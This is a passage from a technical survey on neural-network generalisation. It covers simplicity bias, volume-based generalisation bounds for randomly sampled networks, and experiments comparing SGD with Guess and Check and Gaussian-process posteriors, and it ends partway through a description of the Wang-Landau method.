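| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower complexity |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
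| Gating, which multiplies signals by one another | Raises complexity |
| Number of units per layer | No effect |

Almost every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function. ReLU networks can also express complex functions, but these need precisely adjusted weights that random draws are unlikely to produce. Residual connections lower complexity because they let signals bypass the stacked non-linear steps that increase it.

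Not all neural networks are therefore biased toward simple functions. Teney and colleagues built one with no bias toward any frequency by adding up sine waves of fixed frequencies with random amplitudes. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. It could be trained by gradient descent but was useless in practice.

The same influences appear in GPT-2, a transformer language model. Teney and colleagues gave it random weights, had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (pieces of text), and averaged their complexity. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences. Switching its units to ReLUs made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex. The models were untrained, so the repetition came from the architecture.

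To test whether the preference also affects trained networks, they chose a task with a complex answer. The network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must decide whether the remainder when their sum is divided by M is at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit every training example but failed on new ones.

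Some networks with other units solved all three versions once the experimenters multiplied the signals going into each unit by a suitable constant. A larger constant makes random networks more complex, and the best constant was larger for the harder versions. Networks with some types of unit still failed, even with the best constant. Matching the network's complexity to the task's helps, but networks with similar complexity can still be biased toward different kinds of function.

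### What "simple" means

Whether the remainder task counts as simple depends on the measure. It has low Kolmogorov complexity because its rule can be stated in one sentence, but it is complex by frequency because its answer changes rapidly with the inputs.

Parity is an even clearer case. It outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and a program for it needs only a line or two. For seven inputs, with the input combinations in counting order, the output list begins 0110 1001 1001 0110. We can build the whole list from a single 0 by repeatedly appending a copy of what we have with the zeros and ones swapped, so a compressor that looks for repeated blocks can shorten it too.

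By other measures, parity is as complex as a function can be. Changing any one input changes the output, which is the equivalent of the highest possible frequency. If we describe parity by listing the input combinations that give the output 1, we need 64 cases, because no two of them can be merged into a shorter one.

How hard a function is to represent also depends on the architecture. A single neuron of the kind in the first table can't compute parity even for two inputs, since that is XOR. A hidden layer of seven ReLUs can compute it for seven inputs, but the weights have to balance exactly to produce a regular zigzag. If the hidden units compute cosines, one unit with every input weight set to π is enough.

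Compression and Kolmogorov complexity can also disagree. Suppose a function has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and its million or so outputs are the binary digits of π. A short program can produce these digits, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out that such an output, though simple, can seem to violate the bound because it looks complex and has high probability. Frequency can differ from Kolmogorov complexity too, since a straight line whose slope has a million random digits has a very low frequency but no short description.

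Having few parameters is a different kind of simplicity, and it predicts generalisation poorly. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. This is consistent with Teney and colleagues' finding that adding units to each layer did not make random networks more complex.

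The claim that simple functions take up more of parameter space has content only if the measure of simplicity is independent of the network. Defining a function's complexity as the number of bits needed to express its volume, so that a function with a share of one in 1,024 has complexity 10, would avoid the disagreement between measures but make the claim true by definition. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also falls as its complexity rises under two other kinds of measure, the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the inputs. All these measures correlate across the functions in their sample, but they differ in which regularities they detect. The evidence for a preference is therefore fairly robust for functions that are simple by several measures, and much weaker for functions like parity.

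### When a preference for simplicity hurts

A preference for simple functions helps only if the right answer is simple. Mingard and colleagues note that their two kinds of network and the learner that chooses evenly would all do equally badly on average across all possible target functions. Real tasks are not a random sample of those functions, but for some tasks a simple answer is worse than a complex one.

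Shah, Tamuly and colleagues constructed tasks of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one, each image was a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class showed a zero and a car, and the other showed a one and a truck, so a network could use either half. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomly shuffling the photographs did not change their answers, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone. If the digits had stopped matching the classes after training, these networks would have failed on images that could still be classified from the photographs.

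In that task the simple feature was at least as reliable as the complex one, but Shah and colleagues also built a task in which it was less reliable. Each example had 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one number predicted the class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but the two classes alternated across seven bands of values, so a network needed six cut-offs to use it. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary, which makes the less reliable number the simplest feature. Fully connected networks relied on it alone and got about 95% of test examples right. When Shah and colleagues removed that number from the data, the same networks reached 100%.

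Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, but this did not solve the problem. On their constructed tasks, they also tried two common remedies, combining several networks and training on examples altered to cause mistakes, and neither worked. They caution that other variants of SGD might still succeed and that their conclusions about ordinary data are conjectures.

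It is also unclear whether function volume explains the result. The networks got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right, more than the 95% achievable from the simple number alone, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. A boundary with six cut-offs would have fitted every example without memorising any. The networks therefore probably did not learn the simplest function available, even though they relied on the simplest feature. Shah and colleagues trained all their networks and drew none at random, so the cause could be the order in which SGD learns features.

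Teney and colleagues provide more direct evidence that architecture plays a part. They placed a coloured band beside each handwritten digit, and in the training data both the colour and the digit predicted the right answer. Networks that computed simple functions with random weights relied on the colour after training. Networks of intermediate complexity were best at using the digit, and more complex networks were less accurate on it. All the networks were trained with gradient descent, so the difference came from how they were built.

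Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a "feature". They propose a rigorous definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that it occurs there. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm some groups in the data even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group may be more complex for the model than another.

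*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues against the usual preference for simple solutions when a problem is hard. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a trivial solution probably depends on a superficial feature of the training data. The paper therefore uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If this network can solve the task, a larger one may be solving it in the same superficial way.

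Another response is to choose the preference to suit the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a learning procedure to design a network's units for each task. For image classification, it produced units almost identical to ReLUs and their close relatives, which suggests that the usual preference for simple functions is close to optimal for that task. For several other tasks, it produced units that favoured more complex functions and performed better than ReLUs.

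## Proofs that a randomly drawn fitting network can generalise

Even a simple function can have a small volume, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself guarantee that random draws will find the right function. Proving that randomly drawn networks generalise requires showing that the function to be learned has enough volume. Since 2024, several papers have proved this for functions that a small network can compute. Their theorems apply to a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, which is what Guess and Check produces, but not to networks trained by SGD.

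### The survival argument

Suppose a target function gives the right label for every input, and a network with randomly drawn weights computes this function with probability p. We call a network bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of new examples. A bad network labels each training example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).

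Averaged over possible training sets, the bad networks that fit the data therefore take up at most e^(−εn) of parameter space. The networks that compute the target always fit the data, and they take up p. So, on average,

bad share of the fitting volume ≤ e^(−εn) / p

and this is below δ once n exceeds (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For example, suppose p is one in a million and ε is 10%. With 138 examples the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing. With 200 examples it is 0.2%, and every 23 examples after that reduce it by a factor of ten.

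The number of parameters affects this bound only through p. Unlike a capacity bound, it also depends on the task. If the labels are random, hardly any draws compute the labelling function, so p is tiny and the guarantee disappears, even for an architecture that can have one with the true labels.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, reach almost the same result by counting guesses. Guess and Check takes about 1/p draws to find a network that computes the target, and it stops there if it has not stopped earlier. In effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions, all drawn without looking at the data. For a fixed list of that length, classical theory requires about ln(1/p)/ε examples. Their theorem states that if n is larger than

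(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

then a randomly drawn fitting network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The slightly larger constant covers the uncertainty about how many guesses the procedure needs.

### Surplus neurons

The argument is useful only if p is not too small, and we might expect it to be far too small in a large network. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output has 101,000 weights, ignoring biases. If each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero, any particular setting of all the weights has a probability of 16⁻¹⁰¹⁰⁰⁰.

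But many settings compute the same function. If the target needs only 10 hidden units, 10 units of the large network can copy them, which fixes their 1,000 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. If the other 990 units have outgoing weights of zero, they don't affect the output, so their 99,000 incoming weights can take any values. In total, only 2,000 weights are constrained, so p is at least 16⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

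That is still tiny, about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. Since ln(1/p) is at most 2,000 × ln 16, or about 5,545, about 55,500 examples are enough for an error of 10%. The constants in the theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues add only about 110 examples when δ is 5%. Including biases raises the number of constrained values to 2,011 and the total to about 55,900 examples.

The table repeats the calculation for other widths, without the small allowance for δ. The last column gives the classical requirement, which comes from counting every setting of the weights.

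| Hidden units | Weights | Constrained weights | Examples for 10% error, random fitting network | Examples for 10% error, every fitting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,100 | 30,500 | 280,000 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 2,000 | 55,500 | 2.8 million |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 11,000 | 305,000 | 28 million |

Each surplus unit adds one constrained weight, which raises the number of examples needed by about 28. The calculation also leaves out some of the target's volume, because the ten copying units could be any ten of the thousand, in any order. If the ten units all differ, counting these arrangements multiplies p by about 10³⁰, but this reduces the number of examples needed by only about 690.

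In deeper networks, a surplus unit has to be cut off from every copying unit in the next layer. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a target with 10 units per layer constrains about 10,000 of the million weights. Buzaglo and colleagues found that this number falls if each unit also has a scaling parameter that multiplies its incoming signal, as some common normalisation methods provide. Setting a unit's scale and bias to zero then switches it off, provided that, like a ReLU, it outputs zero when its input is zero. This reduces the number of constrained values for the same pair of layers to about 2,100. Scaling doesn't help in the example with one hidden layer, because each surplus unit there has only one outgoing weight.

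The guarantee depends on this redundancy, and therefore on how the parameters describe the functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with computer programs written in bits. As in Levin's theorem, short programs come up often if we draw random bits and ignore everything after the first end marker. If we instead list each program once, without any extra bits after its end marker, and draw from the list so that each program is equally likely, a short program is no more likely to come up than a long one. The number of examples needed then depends on the length of the longest program allowed, even when the target program is short.

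Surplus neurons therefore guarantee that any function a narrow network can compute occupies at least a minimum volume of parameter space in a wider network of the same depth. Having a short program that computes the function is not enough to guarantee this.

### Continuous weights and deep lifts

This construction has zero volume when weights are continuous, because a weight drawn from a continuous range is never exactly zero. Buzaglo and colleagues extended their result to continuous weights only for networks with one hidden layer, and they had to assume that the training examples stay some distance from the boundaries where the target's units switch. For normally distributed inputs, that distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

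Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed these restrictions for ReLU networks of any depth. They draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly from those whose weights lie between −M and M and whose training outputs are all within a tolerance τ of the correct values. They assume that a smaller network of width w and depth d matches the target to within τ/2 on every input. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the drawn network is off by more than τ is then at most of order

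wdWD / n

if we leave out logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

The proof "lifts" the small network into the large one, meaning that it constructs a region of large networks that behave almost like the small one. In each layer, w units copy the small network and the other W − w stay off. The off units have a strongly negative bias and nearly zero weights on the signals from the copying units, so their total input is always negative and the ReLU outputs exactly zero. Their outgoing weights only multiply zero, so those weights can take any value in the allowed range. About wW weights per layer are constrained and the rest are free, much as in the discrete case.

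The copying weights must also be allowed to vary, since fixing them exactly would again give zero volume. Each can take any value in a short interval around its value in the small network. The small network must therefore be stable, meaning that its output changes by at most τ/2 when all its weights change slightly at once.

Depth can make this hard to achieve. In a chain of five units that each multiply their input by 10, an input of 1 produces an output of 100,000. Raising the first weight by 0.001 changes the output by 10. In general, the permitted interval can shrink exponentially with the small network's depth. The magnitude of the logarithm of the interval's size then grows in proportion to depth, which gives the factor d in the rate.

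Some deep networks are much more stable than this worst case. Madhow and Wang give Barron functions as an example, which a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer can represent. A narrow, deep network can approximate these functions, and its sensitivity to changes in the weights grows only linearly with depth. For these functions, with the width and the number of inputs fixed, the random network's error falls with more data about as fast as the error of the best known methods, even though the draw doesn't favour any fitting network over another.

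The theorem is less useful for calculating how much data a particular network needs. For a small network with w = 10 and d = 3 inside a large one with W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, far below the large network's roughly nine million weights. But with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic factor in the full theorem raises the figure to about 8.3 million. Reaching an error of 10% would then require more than 80 million examples, before including the unspecified constant.

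### Training data with wrong labels

The survival argument assumes that the target fits every training example. If some labels are wrong, the target doesn't fit them, so any network that fits all the training data must have memorised the errors. Proving that such networks still generalise requires showing that memorising a few errors doesn't reduce the fitting volume too much.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, did this for deep networks with two-valued weights and units that output 0 or 1. They built a network from a copy of the target and a second part that flips the copy's answer on the mislabelled examples. If a share ε of n labels is wrong, recording which ones takes about H(ε)n bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The second part needs only about that many weights, plus terms that grow more slowly than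 n.

With 10% of the labels wrong, H is 0.469, so the fitting networks take up at least about 2^(−0.469n) of the space. By the survival argument, a network that disagrees with noisy labels at a rate e fits the data with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Since 2^(−0.469) is about 1 − 0.28, networks with e above 28% make up a negligible share of those that fit when n is large.

When the label errors occur independently of the inputs, Harel and colleagues prove a sharper result, that the network's error on noisy test labels is close to 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% for 10% noise. By comparison, the target itself would have an error of 10%, and guessing between two equally common classes would have an error of 50%. An 18% error means that the network disagrees with the target on about 10% of inputs. This "tempered" overfitting does some harm, but much less than memorising without generalising.

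The theorem requires many more than d₀² log d₀ examples, where d₀ is the number of inputs to the network, but few enough that the same input is unlikely to appear twice with different labels. For evenly distributed inputs, this means far fewer than 2^(d₀/2) examples.

Madhow and Wang use a similar idea with continuous weights. For each corrupted label, four ReLUs produce a narrow bump in the output, centred on the example's value for the first input and just high enough to fit that label. If the first input's values are spread out enough, no other training example falls within the bump. Madhow and Wang then attach these bumps to the small network and lift the combination. The bumps are needed only to prove that enough fitting networks exist, and the network drawn need not contain any.

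With m corrupted labels, their bound is of order W(wD + m)d/n. As the data set grows, the bound goes to zero if the corrupted share does too. If the share stays at ε, the bound never falls below about Wε. For a network of width 100 with 1% of labels corrupted, this floor is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang also point out that the bound eventually rises with the logarithm of n when the share is constant. For large training sets, Harel and colleagues' bounds do not contain a factor of width, but they apply to a more restricted kind of network.

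### A case where width makes random sampling fail

All these bounds on the error grow with width, but that does not prove that wider random networks generalise worse. Alexander and colleagues proved that wider networks do generalise worse in one setting, matrix factorisation, where the learner represents a table of numbers as a product of several matrices. The training data are weighted sums of the table's entries, too few to determine the whole table. The true table has low rank, meaning a few patterns of rows and columns generate all of it.

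For example, suppose the top row of a two-by-two table is 1, 2 and the bottom row starts with 3. If the table has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must be 6. A learner that prefers low rank can therefore fill it in.

A wide random factorisation has no such bias. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the hidden units, and as the width grows, the entries become more like independent draws from a normal distribution. In the limit, knowing that three of them are near 1, 2 and 3 gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as the width tends to infinity, a random factorisation that fits the training data does no better on the unmeasured part of the table than one drawn without using the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

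This theorem covers networks of any fixed depth whose activation reverses the sign of its output when the sign of its input is reversed, such as tanh or no activation at all, but not ReLU. It also assumes that the tolerance on the training loss stays fixed as the width grows, so a tight enough tolerance at each width might still restore generalisation.

The comparison with gradient descent relies on an earlier theorem for two matrices and no activation. If training starts from very small weights and the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank table, gradient descent recovers the table with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. Random sampling is therefore provably worse in this case, as it lacks gradient descent's bias towards low rank when the width is large.

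Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, one direction dominates, so the product is close to rank one even before the learner sees any data. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability that a random fitting factorisation generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of matrices. They assumed a true table of rank exactly one, no activation, and a rescaling that keeps the product from growing or shrinking with depth. Random sampling succeeds here because it favours products close to rank one, and the true table happens to have rank one. The theorem doesn't cover a true table of rank two, which would not match this bias.

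They also ran experiments on five-by-five tables of rank one with 15 measurements. Random sampling got worse with width until it did no better than chance, and it improved with depth up to ten matrices. The same happened with leaky ReLUs, which the theorems do not cover. Leaky ReLUs weaken negative signals without removing them. Gradient descent did well throughout with tanh or no activation, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLUs.

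These results are consistent with the positive theorems. In the table of widths above, the number of examples needed rises with the number of hidden units, so with a fixed amount of data the guarantee disappears once the network is wide enough. Alexander and colleagues keep the data fixed, and a five-by-five table allows at most 24 independent measurements before the data determine it completely. Random sampling can therefore succeed at any given width with enough data, even though it can fail with any given amount of data when the network is wide enough.

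### How much the theorems establish

The positive theorems depend most heavily on the assumption that a small network can compute the target. Nobody knows whether such a network exists for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error on a real data set, even for handwritten digits. They therefore calculated how small the target network would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of standard networks on ImageNet. To match a ResNet18 with 30% error, the target network could have an eighth as many channels per layer as the ResNet18 and about 241,000 parameters. To match a ResNet50 with 25% error, it could have a twentieth as many channels as the ResNet50 and about 159,000 parameters. Networks of these sizes can compute complicated functions, so the assumption isn't absurd. But the calculation doesn't show that they could label ImageNet correctly,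 and standard training might fail to find such a network even if it existed.

A narrow target can also represent fewer functions. In the worked example, the target's 10 hidden units depend on only 10 combinations of the 100 inputs, so its output can't change along the other 90 directions. This matters less for convolutional networks, whose first layer usually has only three input channels, one for each colour.

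If even the best small network makes some mistakes, one can accept any network whose training error is close to the small network's error. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case, but the data required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the worked example, getting within 10 percentage points of the small network's error would take about 1.1 million examples, twenty times as many as before. Madhow and Wang allow the small network to be wrong on a small share of inputs but still require the large one to fit every training example. Their result therefore covers targets with a sudden jump, which no ReLU network can match everywhere because its output is continuous.

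Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems do not directly apply to SGD. In the worked example, with 60,000 data points, networks that generalise badly take up less than 10⁻¹⁹⁷ of the fitting volume on average. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that a training algorithm that generalises badly must have a significant probability of landing in this tiny set, and they ask when practical algorithms are biased towards it. The set's small volume cannot by itself rule out that SGD finds these networks, because an algorithm can have a much stronger bias than the factor of 10¹⁹⁷ this would take. Each individual setting of the weights has a share of only about 10⁻¹²¹⁶¹⁶, so an algorithm that always ended at the same setting would favour it by a factor of about 10¹²¹⁶¹⁶.

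The classical bound does cover SGD. With 2.8 million examples, probably no bad network in the worked example fits the data, so any method that fits the data will generalise. Between about 55,000 and 2.8 million examples, the theorems guarantee only that bad networks are rare among those that fit, and whether training avoids them depends on the algorithm.

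## Random sampling compared with SGD

Theorems about randomly drawn networks help explain SGD only if the networks SGD finds are roughly like a random draw from those that fit the training data. Several groups have tested this by comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones. Their results range from close agreement to large differences. In some experiments the trained networks generalise better, and in others the random ones do.

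### The strong and weak volume hypotheses

Scherlis and Belrose separate versions of the volume hypothesis that make different demands on SGD. The strong version holds that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive, and reweights it by how well each setting fits the data. The reweighted distribution is the posterior, and its density is proportional to

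ρ(θ) e^(−L(θ))

where ρ is the prior, here the distribution of starting weights, and L is the loss summed over the training examples. If training sampled from this distribution, one kind of solution could win out over another with the same loss only by taking up more of parameter space, as measured by the prior. Guess and Check does this exactly for a simpler posterior, which rules out every setting that makes a training error and leaves the rest with their prior weights.

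In the weak version, the basin volume hypothesis, the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, but training may favour some points within a region over others. The architecture would still determine how well networks generalise if the networks within each region behave alike.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise of equal strength in every direction to each gradient step, satisfies it in principle. But it would have to run for an unrealistically long time before its position stopped depending on where it started. SGD would also have to run too long, and its noise, which comes from the choice of training batch, is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply.

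Whether SGD matches random sampling from the posterior depends on its noise, as the two-parameter loss ½x² + 50y² shows. The curvature is 1 along x and 100 along y, so with a flat prior the posterior has a standard deviation of 1 along x and 0.1 along y. Equally strong noise in both directions reproduces this ratio. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, the extra noise along y offsets the stronger pull towards the minimum, and the parameters end up equally spread in both directions, unlike the posterior. Noiseless gradient descent in very small steps doesn't match the posterior either. It shrinks the distance along y by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ in the time it takes to shrink the distance along x by a factor of e.

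*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its noise were the same everywhere in parameter space and equal in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with suitable settings the bouncing can approximate the posterior there. However, that result describes the spread around a single optimum, while the weak hypothesis is about which of many optima SGD reaches. The weak hypothesis can therefore be true even though the strong one fails.

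Scherlis and Belrose also suggest that volume could explain why adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, often generalise worse than SGD. In their view, these methods move partly as if they were searching among functions instead of parameters, so simple functions lose some of the advantage their larger volume gives them. If so, the choice of optimiser affects any test of the hypothesis, and several of the experiments below used Adam.

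### Comparing the probabilities of individual functions

The most detailed test compares how often SGD finds each function with that function's posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for several kinds of network in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. Even by this definition, 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰, fitted the training data.

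To measure how likely SGD is to find each function, the researchers trained a million networks from random starts. They stopped training each network once it classified every training image correctly at the end of a pass through the data, then counted how often each function appeared.

The posterior was harder to measure, because a randomly drawn network has almost no chance of fitting 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that random networks with infinitely wide layers compute. With squared error as the loss, a formula gives the posterior directly. They drew a million functions from this posterior and counted them in the same way.

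The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. In both cases, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and the two probabilities for each of them usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average function had a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so such close agreement could not arise by chance. Average test error was also similar, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. The researchers concluded that the architecture, not SGD, is the main source of the preference for functions that generalise.

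The number of matching functions overstates how detailed the agreement is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate the probability of a whole function from the error rates on the 100 individual images. If both methods misclassify one badly written digit half the time and always get the other 99 images right, they will produce the same two functions, each with a probability of 50%. Any two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same images will agree on the probabilities of many functions. The experiment is good evidence that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same images, but quite different accurate classifiers would probably also show some agreement of this kind.

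The Gaussian process predicted the outcomes of SGD better than the neural tangent kernel did, even though the Gaussian process involves no gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network when the steps are extremely small. Functions sampled from this theory accounted for only 65.8% of the trained networks, although Mingard and colleagues drew ten times as many samples from it.

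### Second-order differences and corrupted labels

Mingard and colleagues describe the remaining differences between training and the posterior as "second order", and some of them depend on the training settings. With Adam and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, average test error on the digits was 1.13% with a batch size of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and brought the probabilities of the most common functions close to those at 128. With squared error, larger batches generalised better. The choice of optimiser also had a slight effect. Adam and Adagrad tended to find similar functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed.

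Reducing the error from 2.67% to 1.13% removes more than half of the mistakes, which is a large improvement for an engineer. Mingard and colleagues call this improvement second order because they separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how tuning can improve them further. Guessing would give an error of 50%, and all these settings avoid nearly all of that error.

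The agreement was much weaker with 20% of the training labels randomised. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the draws from the Gaussian process but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Training still found nearly all the functions with a high posterior probability, but most runs ended at other functions.

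Their explanation is that corrupted labels make the posterior less concentrated. When one function has a million times the volume of another, SGD probably reaches the larger one more often, even if its path also depends on many other things. When the volumes are closer, those other influences can determine which one SGD finds. They point to a similar effect in evolution, where random mutation and selection tend to reach RNA shapes roughly in proportion to how often random sequences fold into them. The search finds common shapes first and does not run long enough to reach equilibrium. This analogy would support something like the weak volume hypothesis without requiring SGD to be a Bayesian sampler, but it is not a proof. The explanation also implies that the close agreement on clean data may not carry over to tasks in which no small set of functions dominates.

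All these comparisons rely on a Gaussian process approximation. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to reduce this problem, and earlier work had shown that Gaussian processes accurately describe the functions of untrained networks of finite width. But Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found larger differences from SGD when they estimated the posterior of finite networks by sampling weights. For loss functions other than squared error, the comparisons needed a further approximation, and the match with SGD was less exact.

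### Guess and Check on very small training sets

Drawing the weights of a finite network directly avoids the Gaussian process, but it is feasible only for very small training sets. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Like Huang and colleagues, they could deliberately train networks that fitted the data but failed on other examples. Ordinary SGD did not end at such solutions. To test whether SGD itself was the reason, they trained networks without gradients, using Guess and Check and a search method that needs only the value of the loss. They reported that, with few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, and concluded that the preference for good solutions does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

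Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with different starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method and each distribution of weights, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check's accuracy hardly changed.

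The first distribution puts SGD at a disadvantage because it makes the network's outputs too large. In a layer whose units each have 400 inputs, weights drawn between −1 and 1 make the typical signal about eight times larger than in the layer before. After four such layers, the signal is more than 4,000 times larger. Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, avoids this by drawing smaller weights for units with more inputs.

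SGD stops making progress early when a network's outputs are large. With cross-entropy, the gradient from an image depends on how far the score for the right class exceeds the score for the wrong one. The gradient factor is about 0.27 when the difference is 1 and about 10⁻¹³ when it is 30. Once a network with huge outputs classifies every training image correctly, the gradients almost vanish and SGD barely changes the weights, even if the decision boundary passes very close to some of the images. Peleg and Hein therefore say that Chiang and colleagues compared random networks with networks that SGD had barely optimised. Guess and Check does not have this problem, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number does not change any classification in a ReLU network without biases.

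Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted every training image. Test accuracy improved in almost all cases, and the final networks were much like those SGD reached from an ordinary start. So at least part of SGD's advantage arises after the training error reaches zero, while SGD is still lowering the loss.

These results count against both versions of the volume hypothesis for this task. If SGD chose fitting networks in proportion to their volume, its average test accuracy should have been about 83%, not 96%. But the results also suggest that the architecture matters, because the random networks scored about 33 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between two digits. SGD added about 13 more.

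### Comparing networks with the same loss

One could object that the comparison is unfair, because Guess and Check accepts any network that makes no training errors, while SGD continues to a much lower loss. Random networks with an equally low loss might generalise just as well. Chiang and colleagues did compare networks with similar losses, which led to a second dispute, about how to measure the loss.

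Scaling up a layer's weights in a ReLU network lowers the loss on correctly classified images without changing any classification, so the raw loss is not a useful measure. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Peleg and Hein argue that this correction is misleading when the networks differ in width. For example, a layer that passes on 100 signals unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, and one that passes on 400 signals unchanged has a norm of 20. Neither layer makes any signal larger, but the correction divides the wider network's outputs by a number twice as large. A wide network must therefore separate the classes more clearly than a narrow one to get the same normalised loss.

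They propose dividing instead by the greatest rate at which the output changes with the input. If this rate is exact, the result is a lower bound on the distance between an image and the decision boundary. They estimate the rate from the training and test images, so the bound is approximate.

Among random networks with the same normalised loss, wider networks generalise better under Chiang and colleagues' correction but worse under Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction.

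Neither measure allows a proper comparison between random and trained networks with the same loss, because well-initialised SGD reaches much lower normalised losses than Guess and Check does. Peleg and Hein made a partial comparison using SGD networks trained for a single pass through the data, whose normalised losses were in about the same range as those of the random networks. At the same loss, the SGD networks still had better average test accuracy, which suggests that lower loss is not the only source of SGD's advantage.

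### How the Wang-Landau method works

Guess and Check is impractical for training sets much larger than these tiny ones, because random guessing among ten classes gets all 30 labels right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. To measure such small volumes, researchers have used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a 2001 method from statistical physics. It estimates how many states of a system have each possible energy, even when the counts differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

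Pakman and colleagues use it to estimate g(A, Q), their count of networks at each pair of training and test accuracies. Each pair forms a cell. The algorithm walks through parameter space and tries to spend the same amount of time in every cell, however few settings the cell contains. It starts with the estimate g = 1 for all cells and repeats four steps:

1. Change a few of the weights at random.
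2. Calculate the new training and test accuracy, and so the new cell.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise restore the old weights.
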